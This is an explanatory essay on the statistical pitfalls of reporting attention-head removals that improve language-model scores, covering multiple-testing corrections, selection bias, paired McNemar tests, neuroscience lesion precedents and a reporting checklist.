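Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, zeroed one attention head at a time in an English-to-French translation model and measured BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches a human one. Of the 96 heads in the encoder, which reads the English sentence, only 8 changed the score significantly when removed (p < 0.01, meaning a change this large would occur less than 1% of the time if the head made no difference). Removing any one of 4 of these heads raised the score, by 0.15 to 0.24 points from a baseline of 36.05.

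Removing a head raised the score in 71 of the 96 cases, counting gains that weren't statistically significant. All 96 comparisons use the same intact model and the same sentences, so if the intact model happened to do slightly badly on those sentences, nearly every removal would look like an improvement. The count therefore doesn't show that three quarters of the heads harm translation. The size of a gain isn't a reliable guide to whether a head does harm either. Three removals each raised the score by 0.15 points, but only one of these gains was significant, because the test also depends on how consistent the change is across sentences.

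Even the eight significant results may include a false alarm. If none of the 96 heads had any effect, about one would still pass a 1% threshold. In a smaller example from *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026), six independent tests at a 5% threshold have a 26% chance of at least one false alarm. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 96 heads and an overall threshold of 5%, each p-value must be below about 0.0005. Michel and colleagues estimated their p-values from 1,000 random resamples of the test sentences, which is too few to establish a probability that small.

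They also repeated the experiment on a second set of texts of a different kind. The effects of removing each head had a correlation above 0.5 between the two sets, so they are not all due to chance. But a few very damaging removals could produce much of this correlation, so it doesn't show that the four beneficial removals also helped on the second set.

Searching through many measurements without correcting for the number of tests can produce false findings. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found brain regions that seemed to respond. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar result for BERT, a language model, with its weights set at random. Without the correction, some of the model's internal measurements still correlated with whether a film review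 was positive.

### Searching for the best removal

Luck matters more when researchers search for the removal that helps most. Nguyen and colleagues, for example, tested at least 576 heads individually in each model, then chose from 175 sets made from the best ten.

Suppose that removing any one head changes the result on 100 of 2,000 discovery problems, and that each change is equally likely to fix a wrong answer or break a right one, so no head has a real effect on accuracy. The number of right answers will then typically rise or fall by √100 = 10, or 0.5 percentage points. Among 576 independent attempts, the largest gain will be about 3.1 times that, or about 1.5 points. If the three heads with the largest gains affect different problems, removing all three will raise accuracy on the discovery problems by about 4 points. The expected gain on new problems is zero.

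Smaller discovery sets make this worse. Nguyen and colleagues had only 374 discovery problems for the programming task, MBPP. At the same rate of changes, removing the luckiest head would gain about 3.5 points, and removing the luckiest three would gain almost 10. These figures are probably too high for a real model, because removing different heads tends to change the results on the same borderline problems, so the attempts are not independent.

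Researchers can correct for this selection bias by choosing which heads to remove before measuring the gain on held-out problems. The chosen heads' luck on the discovery problems doesn't carry over, so the new gain is equally likely to be too high or too low. The correction fails if researchers repeat the search several times and publish the version with the best held-out result, because they have then used the held-out problems as another discovery set.

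All twelve of Nguyen and colleagues' held-out results were gains. If the removals made no difference and the results were independent, this would happen about once in 4,096 attempts. The three models answered the same problems, so the results aren't fully independent. Even so, some of the removals very likely helped, though it is less clear which ones.

### A paired test for a small gain

SmolLM3 solved 252 of the 500 held-out programming problems before the removal and 260 after it. To judge whether eight more is a real improvement, one needs to know how many answers changed in each direction. Let *b* be the number of problems that the removal fixed and *c* the number it broke. McNemar's test uses only these problems, because the rest carry no information about a difference between the two versions:

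z = (*b* − *c*) / √(*b* + *c*)

If fixing and breaking are equally likely, *z* will be above 1.96 or below −1.96 about 5% of the time. The next table shows invented examples, each with a net gain of eight.

| Fixed | Broken | z | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 2.83 | 0.008 |
| 12 | 4 | 2.00 | 0.08 |
| 30 | 22 | 1.11 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 92 | 0.58 | 0.61 |

With 30 fixed and 22 broken, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about a third of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from −1.2 to +4.4 points, so the removal could easily have made the model worse. With 8 fixed and none broken, the same gain would be fairly strong evidence.

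The second row shows that the simple formula overstates significance when few answers change. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses a common correction, which subtracts 1 from the difference between the counts. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) instead calculates the exact probability to detect whether a modified model has lost accuracy.

A removal can plausibly turn many right answers wrong and many wrong answers right. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) examined language models after compression, including methods that delete weights or whole layers. Accuracy usually changed by 2% or less, but 5% or more of the answers could change between right and wrong. *When LLMs get significantly worse* reports that such changes also often occur when the model has not been modified. Researchers should therefore run the intact model twice and count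 how many answers change before attributing changes to an ablation.

Pairing also makes the test more sensitive. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends it whenever two models answer the same questions, because the same questions tend to be hard for both. In the example with 30 problems fixed and 22 broken, the standard error of the gain is about 1.4 points. Treating the two results as coming from different sets of problems would raise it to about 3.2.

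Nguyen and colleagues published accuracies but not the numbers of fixed and broken answers, though the accuracies still set limits on *z*. In arithmetic, SmolLM3 got 296 of 1,000 problems wrong before the removal, so the removal can have fixed at most 296. Since the net gain was 131, it can have broken at most 165. Even in this worst case, *z* is 6.1, which is too large for chance to be a plausible explanation. For the eight extra programs, *z* could be anywhere from 0.4 to 2.8.

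The same calculation for all twelve results shows that seven are significant at the 5% level, however the changes were divided. Two of those seven would still be significant under any division after a Bonferroni correction for twelve tests. The other five of the twelve, which include all three programming results, can't be judged without the counts. The worst case makes the extreme assumption that the removal fixed every wrong answer, so more of the gains are probably real than we can prove from these limits.

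### Tests that separate the explanations

Once chance is unlikely, several further tests help to explain the gain. None is decisive alone.

| Test | Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Use another task score | The logit difference improves but the loss gets worse | The component restrains confidence |
| Use another replacement value | The sign changes | The gain depends on what replaced the output |
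| Measure the loss on ordinary text | The loss rises more than after removing random components | The component is useful elsewhere |
| Search for inputs where removal hurts | They have something recognisable in common | The component serves another task |
| Split the component into finer parts | One can remove the harmful effect and keep the useful ones | Interference |
| Remove other components as well | The gain disappears | The component hurts only by interacting with them |

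It makes sense to check the score and the replacement first, because if the sign of the effect depends on the replacement, there may be nothing to explain. The role of the replacement is easy to forget. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built a system in which a language model runs experiments on another model's components and describes what they do. Its instructions say that if replacing a component's output raises a token's probability, the component was interfering with that token or suppressing it. But the replacement comes from another prompt and may itself promote the token. The next instruction partly corrects the rule by telling the language model to consider what information the replacement carries.

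If removing a head raises the loss on ordinary text by 2 nats on one prediction in 200 and changes nothing else, the average rises by only 0.01 nats. It is better to sort the predictions by how much the removal hurts them, look for a pattern among the worst, and check that pattern on new text. The check is needed because sorting picks out chance effects along with real ones, just as searching for the best head does.

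McDougall and colleagues found that copy suppression accounts for 76.9% of head 10.7's effect overall, and for 88.1% on the 1% of predictions that the head affected most. An explanation is more convincing if it works best on the predictions that the component affects most, rather than on those it barely affects.

Knowing what a component does may not explain whether it helps or hurts performance. Haklay and colleagues summarise an earlier analysis of the IOI task in Pythia-160M, which found two heads that perform copy suppression. Head 8.9 suppresses the wrong name, which helps with the task, while head 9.5 suppresses the right name, which hurts it. A researcher therefore also has to say which name each head suppresses.

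Removing components together can show that they interact, but not why. A suppressing head does less harm once the heads that copy the answer are gone, but interference can also disappear, because a feature can't distort the reading of another feature that is no longer active. Distinguishing suppression from interference requires knowing whether the harmful effect is useful on other inputs.

People who only want to improve a model for one purpose may not need to explain why a removal helps. Someone who uses SmolLM3 only for arithmetic could reasonably remove the three heads if the gain holds on the kind of problems they care about. That gain would not justify calling the heads harmful in general.

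### Lesion studies in neuroscience

Neuroscientists faced a similar problem decades earlier, when they found that a second brain injury could undo the effects of a first. In 1966, James Sprague removed a large area of visual cortex from one side of the brain in cats. The cats stopped responding to objects in the opposite half of their visual field. He then removed the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps direct the eyes and head, from the other side. The cats began to turn towards objects in the blind half again, a recovery that became known as the Sprague effect.

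Sprague inferred that the loss of cortex had left the colliculus on the damaged side underactive, and that inhibition from the other side was keeping it that way. The second lesion removed that inhibition. He did not conclude that the colliculus is bad for vision. Removing one colliculus from an otherwise healthy cat makes the animal neglect objects on the opposite side. In network terms, the colliculus removed in the second lesion had a positive contribution in the intact brain and a negative one after the first lesion.

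More than twenty years later, Sprague and his colleagues corrected this careful inference with experiments that traced the important inhibition to fibres from a different structure, the substantia nigra. These fibres cross between the two sides of the brain near the colliculi. The recovery was good evidence that one side was inhibiting the other, but it did not reliably show where the inhibition came from.

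In 1996, Narinder Kapur reviewed many such cases in humans and animals under the name "paradoxical functional facilitation". He distinguished damage that restores a lost function from damage that raises performance above normal. Removing heads from SmolLM3 is more like the second kind, because the intact model had no earlier damage to repair. The Sprague effect is therefore a closer precedent for removals that help only after another ablation.

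Researchers who study neural networks can test such explanations much more easily. They can put a removed component back, repeat the experiment on thousands of inputs, and cut a single connection without damaging nearby ones. So they have less excuse for stopping once they observe that a removal helped.

### A negative head with the wrong sign

Descriptions of negative heads can be wrong even when the original result is clear. To test whether the language models in their system had memorised published findings, Haklay and colleagues asked GPT-5 to describe the IOI circuit from memory. GPT-5 wrongly called head 10.7 a "subject suppressor" that attends to the subject's name and lowers that name's logit.

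A head that lowered the logit of the subject, "John", would increase the lead of "Mary", so removing it would reduce the logit difference. Wang and colleagues found that head 10.7 instead lowers the logit of "Mary", so removing it increases the logit difference. GPT-5 therefore describes a negative contribution as a positive one.

The mistake came from a memory test, so it doesn't show that a system with real experimental results would make it. Haklay and colleagues describe the head correctly in their summary of the circuit. Claude Opus 4.1, which ran the experiments in their system, made a different mistake in the same test. Its published answer lists five of the seven classes of heads and leaves out the negative and backup name movers.

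GPT-5's version is plausible because it gives every head in the circuit a useful function, and it would be right for some heads in other models, such as head 8.9 in Pythia-160M. A simple consistency check would reveal the error. If a head's direct effect is to lower only the wrong answer's logit, removing that effect can't raise the logit difference. Writing "lowers the logit of 'Mary', the right answer" instead of "suppresses a name" makes this check possible.

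### What to report

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that researchers state their exact question, report their uncertainty, and compare their finding with what they would get if the supposed mechanism were absent. It suggests a network with random weights as one comparison, but this is less useful for a beneficial removal because such a network usually can't do the task. A better comparison is to remove the same number of randomly chosen components of the same kind.

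In *evalci*, a software library for comparing language models, Chandrahas (2026) suggests reporting results on a set of questions in one sentence that gives the difference, its 95% confidence interval, the p-value from a paired test and the number of questions. These details can change the conclusion. When Chandrahas reanalysed a ranking of nine models, three of the eight gaps between adjacent models were not significant after correction for all 36 possible comparisons.

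A report of a negative contribution should therefore state:

- the model and the exact component or set of components
- the task, the number of inputs and how the researchers produced them
- the task score before and after the removal, and the order of subtraction
- the replacement value, and whether later components could react to it
- how many components or sets the researchers tried, and whether they measured the gain on new inputs
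- a confidence interval and, for right-or-wrong answers, the numbers fixed and broken
- the effect of removing random components of the same kind
- the effect on ordinary text and on other tasks, or a plain statement that nobody has measured it

The confidence interval should allow for inputs that resemble each other. If a head's effect on the IOI task varies mainly between the 15 templates, 100,000 sentences may give little more information than 15 independent ones. For such data, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* recommends clustered standard errors, which treat related questions as a group.

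The choice of words also matters, because readers often remember the label and forget the conditions.

| Avoid | Prefer |
|---|---|
| "The head is harmful" | "The head lowers this score on these inputs" |
| "The head suppresses the answer" | "The head lowers the logit of 'Mary', the right answer" |
| "The model is better without the head" | "Without the head, the model scores higher on this task and lower on that one" |
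| "The head has no other function" | "Removing the head had no clear effect on the other tasks tested" |

The next paragraph applies these rules to published results on the negative name mover heads, but it lacks a confidence interval and a comparison with random heads.

Heads 10.7 and 11.10 in GPT-2 small lower the logit difference between the right and wrong names on the indirect object identification (IOI) task. Wang and colleagues measured this in their 26-head circuit, replacing every other head with its average over sentences with three unrelated names. Replacing these two heads in the same way raised the mean logit difference from 3.10 to 4.07, so their joint contribution was −0.97. Accuracy has almost no room to improve because the whole model already prefers the right name in 99.3% of sentences. McDougall and colleagues found that head 10.7 helps on web text, where removing it increased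 the average loss by roughly 0.01 nats. They attribute most of the head's effect to copy suppression. The loss figure is for head 10.7 alone, and these results don't show that either head makes GPT-2 small worse overall.
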